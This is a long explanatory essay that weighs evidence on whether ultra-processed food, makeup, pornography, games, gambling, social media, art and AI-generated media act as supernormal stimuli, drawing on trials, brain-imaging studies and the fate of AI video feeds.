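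People lost 1.05% of their body weight on the ultra-processed diet and 2.06% on the minimally processed one. Better nutrition therefore helped even when most of the food was ultra-processed. But the minimally processed diet was less energy-dense, so the trial can't separate the effect of processing from the effect of energy density. Triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, were lower after the minimally processed diet, but LDL cholesterol, which contributes to heart disease, was lower after the ultra-processed one.

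Participants in this trial, unlike those in the NIH trials, rated the flavor of the minimally processed food lower than that of the ultra-processed food, by about one point. Ten people dropped out while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed diet. Some may have left because the food was less appealing, but others may have found it inconvenient, since participants also gave it lower ratings for delivery and preparation. Those who stayed found it easier to control their cravings after eight weeks of minimally processed food than after eight weeks of ultra-processed food. This suggests that ultra-processed food helps to sustain wanting, although participants knew what they were eating and reported on their own cravings.

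*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) tested more directly whether an ultra-processed diet increases later appetite. In this trial, 27 people aged 18 to 25 spent two weeks on a diet with 81% of calories from ultra-processed food and two weeks on a diet with none. Both diets supplied just enough calories to maintain their weight. The researchers also matched the diets' energy density, which removed a likely cause of overeating. After each diet, participants ate as much as they liked from a buffet with both kinds of food.

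Across the whole group, the diet made no difference to how much people ate or how much of it was ultra-processed. Participants aged 18 to 21 ate more after the ultra-processed diet, while those aged 22 to 25 did not. The researchers treated this comparison as exploratory, and the age groups were so small that the difference could easily be a coincidence. The overall result resembles the Dutch sweetness trial, in which months of sweeter food did not make adults like sweetness more.

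### Dopamine and food addiction

Some people say they can't control how much ultra-processed food they eat. By one estimate, 14% of adults who are not in treatment have food addiction (Darcey, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*). Researchers disagree about whether these foods affect the brain the way addictive drugs do. A popular argument is that fat and sugar together trigger an unusually large release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and motivation, and that this makes people keep eating.

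Darcey and colleagues tested the argument on 50 healthy adults, using a brain scan that researchers also use to study drugs. They injected a tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. When the brain releases dopamine, the dopamine displaces some of the tracer and the signal weakens. Each person had one scan after fasting overnight and another that began 30 minutes after they started drinking a vanilla milkshake high in fat and sugar. Stimulant drugs typically weaken the signal by 10–20%. The milkshake had no significant effect on average, and individual responses were not clearly related to body fat.

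The result counts against the claim that a milkshake releases dopamine on the scale of a stimulant drug. It doesn't rule out food addiction, because the scan misses small releases. Nicotine weakens the signal by only about 5%, and some studies have found no effect, yet few people doubt that nicotine is addictive. Darcey and colleagues also excluded people with a history of disordered eating or addiction, so the study left out the people most likely to have trouble controlling their eating.

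Responses varied a lot between people. Those whose scans suggested a release of dopamine rated the milkshake as more pleasant (73 out of 100, versus 48 for the others) and wanted more of it. People with larger responses in some parts of the striatum also ate more cookies at a buffet on another day. These were exploratory findings from many comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

In an earlier pilot study, *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*, Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023) found that a milkshake did trigger dopamine release, both in people of healthy weight and in patients with severe obesity. Darcey and colleagues suspect that positive results from much smaller studies than theirs were due to chance. But unlike Carnell and colleagues, they did not test patients about to have weight-loss surgery.

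Other studies have measured responses to the sight of food. *Ultraprocessed Food Intake, Striatal Response to Food Cues, and Adiposity Gain* (Alves, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) followed 46 children of healthy weight for a year. Children who usually ate more ultra-processed food had stronger responses to food cues in part of the striatum, and children with stronger responses gained more body fat. Eating the food may have made children more sensitive to these cues, or children who were already more sensitive may have eaten more of it. Because the study was observational, it can't show which explanation is right.

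In December 2025 the San Francisco City Attorney sued several large food companies, alleging that they knowingly marketed addictive, hyperpalatable products. DiFeliceantonio, quoted in Scientific American, says that potentially addictive foods are often made to be as delicious as possible and tend to be ultra-processed. Ludwig disagrees that tastiness is the problem and points out that people often binge on rather bland foods, such as bread, popcorn and potato chips.

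Ludwig's examples are a good argument against excessive pleasure as the cause, but they don't rule out addiction. People can want something much more than they enjoy it, as one would expect in an addiction. So far, the evidence shows that some people struggle to control their intake and that combining fat with carbohydrate increases wanting, but not that ultra-processed food affects most people as an addictive drug would.

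### Which failure does the evidence support?

The best-supported explanations, energy density and eating speed, have more to do with when people stop eating than with what attracts them to food. The gut registers calories only after a delay, so people also use bulk and chewing as proxies for the amount of energy in a meal. Dense, soft food provides a lot of energy with little bulk or chewing, so people eat past the point where they would otherwise have stopped.

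The clearest harm therefore comes from eating too much energy, which the body needs in smaller amounts. Both diets in the 2019 trial probably supplied enough of most vitamins and minerals. As with sugar, the individual foods are not always outside the range of what our ancestors ate. Honey has about 3 calories per gram, well above the average for the ultra-processed meals in either NIH trial, but a forager couldn't easily have eaten food that dense at every meal.

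There is less evidence that ultra-processed food separates a signal from the benefit it used to indicate. Unlike a calorie-free sweetener, energy-dense food does provide energy, but without the usual bulk. Bulk has therefore become a less reliable guide to energy, but the signal people respond to still indicates a real benefit. If Brunstrom and colleagues are right about nutritional intelligence, fortified food doesn't mislead it either, because the food does contain the vitamins, though with more calories than fruit and vegetables would supply.

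The trials can't show whether sellers designed their products to make people overeat. In the NIH trials, participants didn't pay for the food, and Hall's team removed the packaging and brand names, so the results show that ordinary commercial products can lead to overeating even without advertising or low prices. But companies also have other reasons to make dense food, since drying it extends its shelf life. The ingredients for the ultra-processed diet also cost less, at $106 a week for 2,000 calories a day, compared with $151 for the unprocessed diet. Proving intent in the San Francisco lawsuit would require evidence from the companies' own records.

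Whether ultra-processed food counts as a supernormal stimulus depends on which response researchers measure. In the NIH trials, people ate more calories of it, but in the 2019 trial they ate less of it by weight at meals, and they didn't report liking it more. The case is stronger for foods that combine fat with carbohydrate, including homemade ones such as croissants, because people will pay more for these than for other foods they like equally.

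## Which other human pleasures fit the description?

Writers also apply the term to pornography, makeup, video games, slot machines and social media, usually with much less evidence than there is about food. Four tests help to show how well each one fits:

1. People evolved to respond to some known natural signal.
2. The product exaggerates that signal, by an amount that someone has measured.
3. People respond more strongly as the exaggeration increases, and more strongly than they do to the natural version.
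4. The response costs people some of what the signal used to bring them, in reproductive fitness or in welfare.

By the strict definition, a stimulus can be supernormal without harming anyone. But most people who use the term mean it as a warning, and they need evidence of harm to justify that.

Even the textbook example, the striped red rod that gull chicks can peck at more than a model head, does not pass every test. It is still unclear which natural signal the rod exaggerates, and preferring it did the chicks almost no harm.

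### Could the idea ever be wrong?

Without such tests, the label can explain any popular product after the fact. Someone can say that a loud, violent film sells well because it exaggerates danger, and that a slow, quiet one sells well because it exaggerates safety. The blog post *The age of superstimuli* applies the term to phone notifications, breakfast cereal, shocking news, films with unrealistically beautiful actors, drugs and online games, and concludes that the modern world will amplify whatever people want, a claim that no product could count against.

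Critics make the same complaint about evolutionary explanations in general. *The roots of rationality* mentions a lingering concern that, without clear constraints, researchers could explain any behavior as optimal in some way. The National Humanities Center's *Does Evolution Explain Our Behaviour?* (2009) calls evolutionary psychology a pseudo-science. It argues that people apply words such as "courtship" back and forth between humans and animals until the two seem alike. On this view, saying that a gull sitting on a plaster egg and a man watching television are both responding to supernormal stimuli does not show that their behavior has the same cause.

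The criticism is fair when a claim rests only on a resemblance, but some claims about supernormal stimuli have led to predictions that turned out to be false. Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation of the rod failed when Ross-Smith tested it, and the idea that sweet food creates a sweet tooth failed in the Dutch trial.

Supporters of the label "supernormal stimulus" can still defend it by switching to a different response. When people turn out not to enjoy ultra-processed food more than other food, supporters can point to how much of it people eat. To prevent this, researchers have to say in advance which signal and which response they mean.

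### Makeup and retouched faces

Women's eyes and mouths usually stand out more from the surrounding skin than men's. *Who's Behind the Makeup?* describes experiments in which the psychologist Richard Russell digitally increased this contrast in pictures of faces. People then rated the women's faces as more attractive and the men's as less attractive, which suggests that contrast is a sign of femininity and that people weren't simply responding to more vivid pictures. Makeup exaggerates this difference by darkening the eyes and mouth relative to the skin. Eyeliner, mascara and eye shadow also make the eyes look larger, which exaggerates another difference between women and men.

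But contrast can't be the whole explanation, because *Makeup increases attractiveness in male faces* found the same effect in men. Makeup also evens out the skin, which makes faces more attractive, and this may be enough to explain the result in men.

Beauty filters raise attractiveness ratings by a large amount and very consistently. *What is Beautiful is Still Good* (2024) compared ratings of 462 face images before and after a filter was applied. The typical face gained 1 point on a 7-point scale, and the least attractive faces gained the most. Ratings stayed the same for 18 images and fell for none.

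That last result suggests that filters mostly make ordinary faces look like attractive ones, rather than taking them beyond the natural range. (The scale may explain part of the result, since a face that already scores 6 can't gain 2 points.) A filter that clears someone's skin is more like the dye on an unripe orange than a giant egg. To show that filtered faces are supernormal, researchers would have to find that people prefer them to the most attractive unfiltered faces.

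Exaggerating a face can also make it less appealing. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* studies the uncanny valley, the unease people feel when something looks almost human. It notes that enlarging the eyes slightly makes a face, especially a woman's, more attractive, but that unusual features can produce bad reactions as well as good ones.

Makeup therefore passes the tests for a signal and an exaggeration, and Russell's experiments are good evidence that the response grows, at least over the range he tried. The evidence of harm is weaker. Makeup could mislead someone about a possible partner's age or health, but to show that this does harm, researchers would have to find that people who chose partners in makeup were worse off for it. The wearer often benefits, for example through larger tips. Studies have also found that makeup affects jury decisions, which could harm people who never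 chose to look at the face.

### Pornography

The sight of a possible mate is a natural signal, and *Is Internet Pornography Causing Sexual Dysfunctions?* argues that online pornography exaggerates it. Video arouses people more than other pornography or fantasy does, new material more than familiar material, and material they choose themselves more than a collection someone else has chosen. An internet user gets all three at once and can switch to something new with a click.

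These studies compare pornography with other pornography and with fantasy, but the definition requires comparing it with the natural stimulus, which is another person. It is also unclear whether endless novelty counts as an exaggeration. People evolved to respond to new partners, and a website shows more of them in an hour than anyone could have met in a lifetime. That number is outside the ancestral range, but each image may be no more attractive than an ordinary person.

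Burch and Widman (2023), in *Comic Book Bodies Are Supernormal Stimuli*, compared the waist-to-hip ratios of female comic book characters, the women whom users of a popular pornography site searched for most, and a national sample of American women. A lower ratio means a curvier body. According to PsyPost's *Female Marvel and DC Comics characters are even curvier*, the 1,965 women in the national sample averaged 0.881, and the lowest ratio among them was 0.660. Female characters from DC Comics averaged less than 0.660. The women from the pornography site were less extreme than the comic book characters, but their average was close to 0.660.

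So the characters are beyond the range of real bodies, and the performers are near its edge. But a representative sample of modern Americans is a poor guide to the ancestral range, because it includes many older and heavier women. Burch and Widman also measured bodies rather than people's responses to them. Users may search for a performer because of her face, her fame or the kind of films she makes, so her popularity doesn't show that people respond more as the ratio falls.

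Many people worry that pornography makes real partners seem less attractive. The best-known evidence is a 1989 experiment in which men in relationships looked at either 16 magazine centerfolds or 16 pieces of abstract art. Those who saw the centerfolds then reported less love for their partners. But the experiment included only 30 men. *3 Studies Refute Idea that Exposure to Sexy Centerfolds Harms Men's Relationships* (Lehmiller, 2016) describes three attempts to repeat it, each with at least 120 men. The researchers consulted the original study's lead author and expected to confirm the result, but none of the attempts found an effect.

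A newer experiment did find one. In *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure*, Dolan (2025) reports that the psychologist Alicia McLean showed 144 adults half an hour of a pornographic pirate film, an ordinary pirate film or a cartoon about pirates. Heterosexual men who saw the pornographic film rated their partners as less attractive and desirable than heterosexual men who saw the other two did. But about two-thirds of the participants were women, so at most about 16 heterosexual men saw each film. The three larger experiments deserve more weight, although they used still pictures, which may have less effect than a film.

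Another way to look for harm is to see what happens when people stop. Fernandez, Kuss and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a 7-Day Pornography Abstinence Period on Withdrawal-Related Symptoms*, asked 86 Malaysian students who used pornography at least three times a week to try to give it up for a week, while 90 others carried on as usual. The first group cut their use to about 4 minutes a day, compared with about 17 in the other group. They reported no more craving, no worse mood and no more withdrawal symptoms than the others. However, most of the students were fairly light users. In an exploratory analysis, students who used pornography at least daily and also scored high on a scale of problematic use had stronger cravings when they tried to stop.

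Most pornography users report no problems, but a minority struggle. The World Health Organization recognizes compulsive sexual behavior disorder but classes it as an impulse control disorder, because there isn't enough evidence to call it an addiction. *Novelty, conditioning and attentional bias to sexual rewards* found that 22 men with compulsive sexual behavior preferred new sexual images more strongly than 40 other men did, and their brain responses to repeated sexual images faded more. This preference may be a cause or a result of their heavy use.

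Pornography passes the test for a natural signal and, if novelty counts, the test for exaggeration. The comparison with real partners is missing, and there is good evidence that pornography harms welfare only for a minority of users. Someone who watches it instead of looking for a partner may have fewer children, but, as with contraception, this lower fitness wouldn't show that they are worse off.

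### Video games and gambling machines

*Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* notes that Barrett's examples of supernormal stimuli include highly engaging video games. Games offer things that people probably evolved to want, such as new places to explore, skills to master and a higher rank among other players, and they provide them faster than ordinary life does. A beginner on the violin may wait months for a sign of progress, while a game can supply one every few minutes.

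This makes the exaggeration easy to measure, at least for the speed of rewards. To test the response, a researcher could give players the same game with different reward rates and measure how long they choose to play. Total playing time alone can't show whether the rewards are responsible, because people also spend a lot of time on good games.

The World Health Organization recognizes gaming disorder, so gaming clearly harms some players. In the general population, the problem seems smaller than with social media. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a survey of 1,933 American adults about which things they did too much or too little. Social media ranked near the top, with exercise, saving and unhealthy food, while video games ranked near the bottom, with alcohol and cigarettes, perhaps partly because many adults don't play them.

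Gambling has stronger evidence of harm. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction, in which people have difficulty stopping despite harmful consequences. It is less obvious what gambling exaggerates, but it may be the unpredictability of rewards. Hunters often come home with nothing, so continuing to try after several failures may well have helped our ancestors avoid going hungry.

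A slot machine offers the same pattern at a much higher speed. Someone making 600 one-dollar bets an hour sees more wins and losses in that hour than a hunter does in a year. If the machine pays back an average of 90 cents per dollar, they lose an average of 10 cents a bet, or $60 an hour. Persistence helps a hunter find game, but it only adds to a gambler's average losses.

This account is plausible, but it rests on analogy. A proper test would vary the speed of play or the pattern of wins, keep the average loss per hour the same, and measure how long people played. Slot machines meet the cost criterion, at least for people with gambling disorder, but the claim that they exaggerate a natural signal remains a hypothesis.

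Craving doesn't prove that something is harmful, since people can miss something because it was good for them. Fernandez and colleagues cite a review in which craving was the most common effect of giving up gambling, games, phones or social media. The same review found that regular users with no apparent problem can also have withdrawal-like symptoms, including when they give up exercise.

### Social media

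People evolved in small groups, where it was useful to know what others were doing and to have their approval. Social media provides more of both than any small group could. Companies also keep refining their apps by A/B testing, which means showing different versions to different users and comparing the results. This makes social media a reasonable candidate, and researchers have measured its harms more carefully than those of the other products here.

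Allcott and colleagues divide addiction into habit formation, in which using something now makes people use more of it later, and a self-control problem, in which people plan to use less but don't follow through. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit formation, the researchers spent three weeks paying some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the other participants.

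To test for self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits on their own apps. Nobody was required or paid to use the limits, but 89% did, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. A person with no self-control problem would have no reason to pay for this, since they could just put the phone down.

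Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The researchers had guided people through setting their limits, so the feature would probably have had less effect if people had needed to find it themselves. The experiment also took place before short videos became so popular, and it included no one under 18.

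Cutting down made people feel only a little better. The paid group's overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Most of the gain came from better concentration. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety showed no clear change. In a 2025 study by Allcott and others, people who gave up Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks improved by about 0.05 standard deviations.

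People can use something too much and still be glad to have it. The estimated loss from self-control problems is $4.62 per person every three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

Those estimates assume that everyone else stays on the platform, and that assumption matters a great deal. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* describes an experiment in which researchers asked 1,000 college students what it would take for them to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks.

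| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Amount non-users would pay for users to leave | $67 | $39 |
| Active users who would be better off without the platform | 64% | 48% |

The first two rows are consistent because they measure different things. A student who quits TikTok alone ends up $59 worse off than now, while a student whose whole group quits ends up $28 better off. Being the only one left out is therefore $59 + $28 = $87 worse than having the whole group off TikTok. Students stay largely to avoid that loss. These figures come from an early version of the study. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), the published version, also concludes that the platforms benefit students by the usual measure but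 harm them once the effect on non-users is counted. Both versions cover only students, so the result may not apply to older adults.

A collective trap can exist without a supernormal stimulus. The same researchers found that 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves would prefer a world without those brands, and that 91% of iPhone owners would rather Apple released a new model every other year. An annual release date doesn't exaggerate a natural signal. If much of the harm from social media comes from the fear of being left out, that harm would remain even if the apps were dull.

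Social media therefore leaves many users worse off, as the description requires, though the effect is small on average. It also has a plausible natural signal, and researchers could count how many more contacts users have than they would in a small group. But in the experiments, researchers changed how long people spent on the apps or asked them about leaving, and did not vary the signal. To test the response, they would have to vary how much approval people received and see whether those who got more came back more often.

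### Fiction, music and imaginary worlds

Art also exaggerates natural signals, but few people want to be protected from it. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* argues that artists tend to strengthen the effects of sights people evolved to find rewarding, and that this can explain why people spend so much time on art even if it does nothing for survival or reproduction.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument about music in *How the Mind Works* (1997), calling it "auditory cheesecake". People evolved tastes for the sweetness and fat that cheesecake combines, but not for cheesecake itself. In Pinker's view, music likewise combines sounds that stimulate abilities people evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech and hearing emotion in a cry.

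Dubourg and Baumard (2022), in *Why imaginary worlds?*, explain why so many popular stories take place in invented worlds. Many species evolved a preference for exploring, which leads them to new environments. An invented world satisfies this preference without a journey. A reader of *The Lord of the Rings* can study the map of a whole continent in an evening, but will learn nothing about where to find food or water. The reader gets the pleasure of exploring without the knowledge of real places that exploring used to bring, much as diet soda provides sweetness without calories.

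Moore and Hills (2022), in *The evolution of imagination and the adaptive value of imaginary worlds*, object that this account makes imaginary worlds a mere by-product of exploring, enjoyable but not useful. They argue that imagination is ancient and adaptive. If they are right, a novel may exercise an ability that helps people in real life, and the proxy has not failed even when judged by fitness. Even if Dubourg and Baumard are right and novels add nothing to anyone's fitness, readers still get the good story they wanted.

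Art can still have drawbacks. Someone who reads all night will be tired at work, and a concert takes time and money that could have gone elsewhere. Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to separate these drawbacks from more worrying ones. Entertaining and addictive features both increase the time people spend on an app, but people choosing in advance would allow themselves more of the entertaining kind and less of the addictive kind. Many people buy concert tickets months ahead and pack novels for a vacation, while the participants in the 2020 experiment were willing to pay for a device that shut their apps. Even with the same product, one player may keep a weekend free for a new game while another asks a friend to hide the console.

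## Can AI-generated media and products outdo what people evolved to respond to?

A social media app selects from posts people have already made. An app with a generative model, which is software that produces new text, pictures or video, can also make the posts. It could therefore find stimuli that no person has thought of and adjust them to suit each viewer.

### The generate-and-score loop

A video feed that makes its own clips for one viewer could work like this:

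1. The generative model makes a batch of clips, some of them variations on clips the viewer watched to the end yesterday.
2. The feed shows the clips and records how long the viewer watches each one.
3. A second model, the scoring model, learns from these records to predict how long the viewer would watch a new clip.
4. The generative model makes thousands more clips, and the feed keeps only the few with the highest predicted scores.
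5. The viewer watches those, the new records correct the scoring model, and the process starts again.

Tinbergen had to make each dummy by hand and show it to a chick. In the video feed, the scoring model does most of the testing, so it can reject thousands of clips without showing them to the viewer.

A generative model could increase a clip's appeal using far fewer new clips than a feed that only ranks existing ones. Suppose the appeal of human-made clips to one viewer follows a bell curve. The best of a thousand clips will typically be about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.86, so the feed needs almost a million more clips to gain 1.62 standard deviations. A generative model could instead make a thousand variations on the best of the first thousand. If the variations are on average as appealing as the original, and their appeal varies half as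 much as that of human-made clips, the best of them will typically gain the same amount (0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62). The model can then repeat the process with the best variation.

A real loop would increase appeal more slowly. Most variations on a very good clip are probably worse than the original, and appeal may peak, as the appeal of sweetness does for many people. The scores are also scarce and noisy. Someone who watches 15-second clips for an hour a day supplies 240 scores a day, and each depends partly on their mood and on whether the phone rings. A feed would probably have to combine scores from many similar viewers, which would make it less personal.

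The loop uses predicted watching time as a proxy for actual watching time, and actual watching time as a proxy for how much the viewer gets out of the clip. If the predictions are wrong, the viewer gets dull clips and leaves, so the company finds out quickly. But if watching time is a poor measure of what viewers get out of clips, the company's figures can look excellent while viewers keep watching clips that do them little good.

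### A working loop for Facebook ads

The clearest public example of such a loop in business comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they improved it. They collected pairs of past ads that differed only in their wording and trained a scoring model to predict which had drawn more clicks. Then they trained a language model to write text that scored well. They penalized length, because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long. They also penalized text that strayed too far from the original model's writing, to limit how strongly training optimized for the score.

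For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers got either the new model or an older one that imitated well-written ads. The new model raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%, though the gain could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with the new model also created more versions of their ads, averaging 19.9 compared with 16.8 for those with the older model.

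The experiment shows that a record of people's clicks can make a generative model better at getting clicks. It doesn't show that the model writes better ads than people do, since the comparison was with another model. The feedback loop also had only one cycle, using old data, and advertisers chose which suggestions to run. Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. They did not measure whether buyers were happy with what they bought.

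### Images that excite neurons

The best demonstration that a machine search can beat natural stimuli is a study of single brain cells in monkeys. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded from neurons in an area that helps to recognize objects. They showed each neuron 40 random gray textures, each for a tenth of a second, and counted how often it fired. A program kept the ten images that had worked best, then mixed and altered the numerical codes behind the more successful images to make 30 new codes, which a generative network turned into pictures. The process ran for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

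The neurons' response to the synthetic images rose in 45 of 46 experiments. A neuron's strongest responses to synthetic and natural images differed reliably in 25 experiments, and the synthetic image produced the stronger one in 24 of those. Among 2,550 natural images, one neuron responded most to the faces and torsos of monkeys. In three separate runs, the program, guided by the same neuron's responses, produced a brown shape topped by a small pink or brown patch with dark spots.

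Ponce and colleagues suggest that such images may lie beyond anything a monkey would normally encounter. This makes them a close parallel to the striped rod, with a neuron in place of the chick, although some of these preferences were learned. The one neuron that clearly responded more to natural images responded most to pictures of a person who wore a mask and gown to look after the monkeys every day.

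In the same year, researchers at MIT used a computer model of the visual system to design images for neurons in another visual area. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that the neurons were about 40% more active than when the monkeys saw natural images. The model predicted responses to natural images with nearly 90% accuracy, but its accuracy for the synthetic ones was only about 54%. The search still found images that worked, even where the model was less accurate, but it may fail if it moves further from familiar images.

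Results in people have been weaker. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, scanned six people while they looked at natural images chosen, and synthetic images generated, to excite particular brain regions. The natural images for each region were the 40 most promising of 72,000 photographs. The synthetic images excited a face region and a body region no more than these photographs did, and excited a region that responds to written words less. They excited two other regions more, but the researchers had not directly targeted those regions.

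In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) took 65 photographs that should have had little effect on the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, and altered them to increase its predicted response. Many turned into faces with wide smiles, open mouths and visible teeth. In six new volunteers, the altered images activated the amygdala more than the originals did, but no more than the best natural photographs.

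Part of the reason may be that a brain scanner measures many neurons together. The best image for one neuron may barely activate its neighbors, so an average over a whole region leaves less room for improvement. In 2025, searching a large photo collection could have excited a person's amygdala just as well as generating images with AI.

### Why an excited neuron is not an attracted person

Neurons in visual areas help an animal work out what is in front of it, so a strong response to an image does not show that the animal wants to see it. In the 2019 experiments, the animals kept their eyes on a fixed point, and the researchers did not test whether the monkeys preferred the synthetic images or would look at them for longer.

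A single neuron's responses can also be hard to interpret. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, the same neuron might respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. An image that combined the features these pictures share would excite that neuron, but there is no reason to expect people to seek it out. In downes.ca's *Nightmare Images Created by Monkey Brains Solve a Mystery*, Ponce describes watching videos made this way as "creepy overstimulation".

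A better test would let monkeys or people choose freely between the synthetic image and the best natural one, and would score images by those choices from the start. The 2019 search needed as many as 10,000 image presentations. A person watching 240 clips a day would provide that many scores in about six weeks, so such an experiment is feasible.

### AI art, poems, songs and ads

Researchers have compared AI-made work with human work, usually without telling people which is which. The largest comparison of pictures comes from a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in 2024, which *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed in detail. The test had 50 pictures, 24 by well-regarded human artists and 26 by AI. More than 11,000 people judged whether a human or AI had made each one, and the median score was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

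The two pictures most often named as favorites were both AI-made, but the overall results were closer. AI made 52% of the pictures, so people choosing at random would have picked an AI-made favorite 52% of the time. Those who felt most positive about AI art picked one 60% of the time, and those who felt most negative did so 47% of the time. The blog's readers are not typical of the public, and the AI pictures came from people who make AI art, so the test is weak evidence about the average output of an image generator.

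AI has a clearer lead in poetry. In an earlier experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng reanalyzed, 230 people rated five AI-generated poems higher than five human ones, without knowing who had written them.

Studies of AI-generated faces and music have mostly tested whether people can tell them from the real thing, not whether people find them more appealing. People sometimes judge AI-generated faces to be real more often than photographs of real people, but a convincing face isn't necessarily an especially attractive one. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played listeners pairs of songs, one by a person and one from the AI music service Suno, and asked them which was which. Listeners answered more reliably when the two songs were similar, but the task did not measure which song they would rather hear again.

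Ads have attracted more attention because better ones make money. In the second of two experiments in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people preferred ads that a language model wrote using established principles of persuasion to human-written ones 59.1% of the time. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) ran ads on the social media platform X, some made by pairs of people and others by a person working with an AI system. After 4.9 million views and 7,546 clicks, neither kind of team had a clear advantage. An AI model that rated the ads had predicted more clicks for the human–AI teams, which is another reason to be careful about relying on predicted scores.

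AI work can match human work and sometimes beats it by moderate margins. But human paintings and poems are also artificial, so an AI poem that beats a human one may just be a better poem rather than a supernormal stimulus. None of these experiments gradually increased a natural signal to see whether the response kept rising, as the four tests applied to other pleasures require.

### What happens when people know

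People usually like something less when they are told that a machine made it. *LLM-Generated Ads* reports that preference for the AI ads was 21.2 percentage points lower among people who correctly recognized them, though people still preferred the AI ads overall. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people saw identical paintings labeled either "AI-generated" or "human-created". They liked the paintings labeled "AI-generated" less and rated them lower for beauty, novelty and meaning. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites similar findings that people preferred an AI system's written answers only until they learned where the answers came from.

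People also behave as if beauty were evidence of a human maker. In the picture test, they thought a person had made their favorite picture 76.6% of the time, while others thought this of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. Even among people who disliked AI art, at least a third chose an AI-made favorite that they had mistaken for human work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng can't tell whether liking a picture led people to think it was human work or the reverse, because people picked their favorite after making all their guesses. In the poetry experiment, people rated the poems before guessing who wrote them, and they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say a person had written a poem for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point scale.

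These results suggest that part of what people enjoy in art is the thought that someone made it. Extra color or contrast can't replace that thought once they know nobody did, so their response isn't as simple as a gull's response to an egg. By contrast, a cake tastes just as sweet to someone who knows that a factory made it.

The penalty may protect people less than it seems to. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* notes that Amazon readers usually see no label and can only suspect that a book is AI-generated. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that most label studies ask for opinions afterwards, so the label may change only what people are willing to say. It also describes an experiment in which labelling Airbnb profiles as AI-written reduced trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. If enjoyment works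 the same way, an entirely AI-made feed might suffer less than an AI clip among human ones. People can also keep scrolling through clips they would rate poorly, since they can want something without liking it.

### How AI video feeds fared

Meta and OpenAI have both tried to build feeds of AI-generated video. Meta launched Vibes inside its Meta AI app in late September 2025. A few days later, OpenAI launched Sora, an app that let people insert themselves into short AI-generated videos and share them.

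Sora went to the top of Apple's App Store chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Downloads then fell from more than 3 million in November 2025 to about 1.1 million in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that daily users peaked at around a million soon after the launch and then fell by more than half. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing the app.

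Vibes also started with a jump. Singh reports in *Meta Vibes AI video feed drives millions of new users* that the Meta AI app went from about 775,000 daily users to 2.7 million in four weeks. Social Media Today attributed the jump to novelty. According to internal documents summarized in Briefly's *Internal documents show how many people are using Meta's Vibes AI feed*, Vibes itself had about 2 million daily users in early November 2025 and was growing 1% a week. At that rate it would have had about 3.4 million a year later. Threads, Meta's text-based app, already had 150 million. There is no good public figure for how Vibes did in 2026.

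Many critics dislike this material and call it "slop", meaning AI content mass-produced with little care. The New Statesman's *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* (Dorn, 2025) uses the label in its title. But Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* calls Vibes "genuinely compelling", though it reports soon tiring of Sora. A few reviews can't show how common the distaste is, and the label experiments are better evidence that it extends beyond critics.

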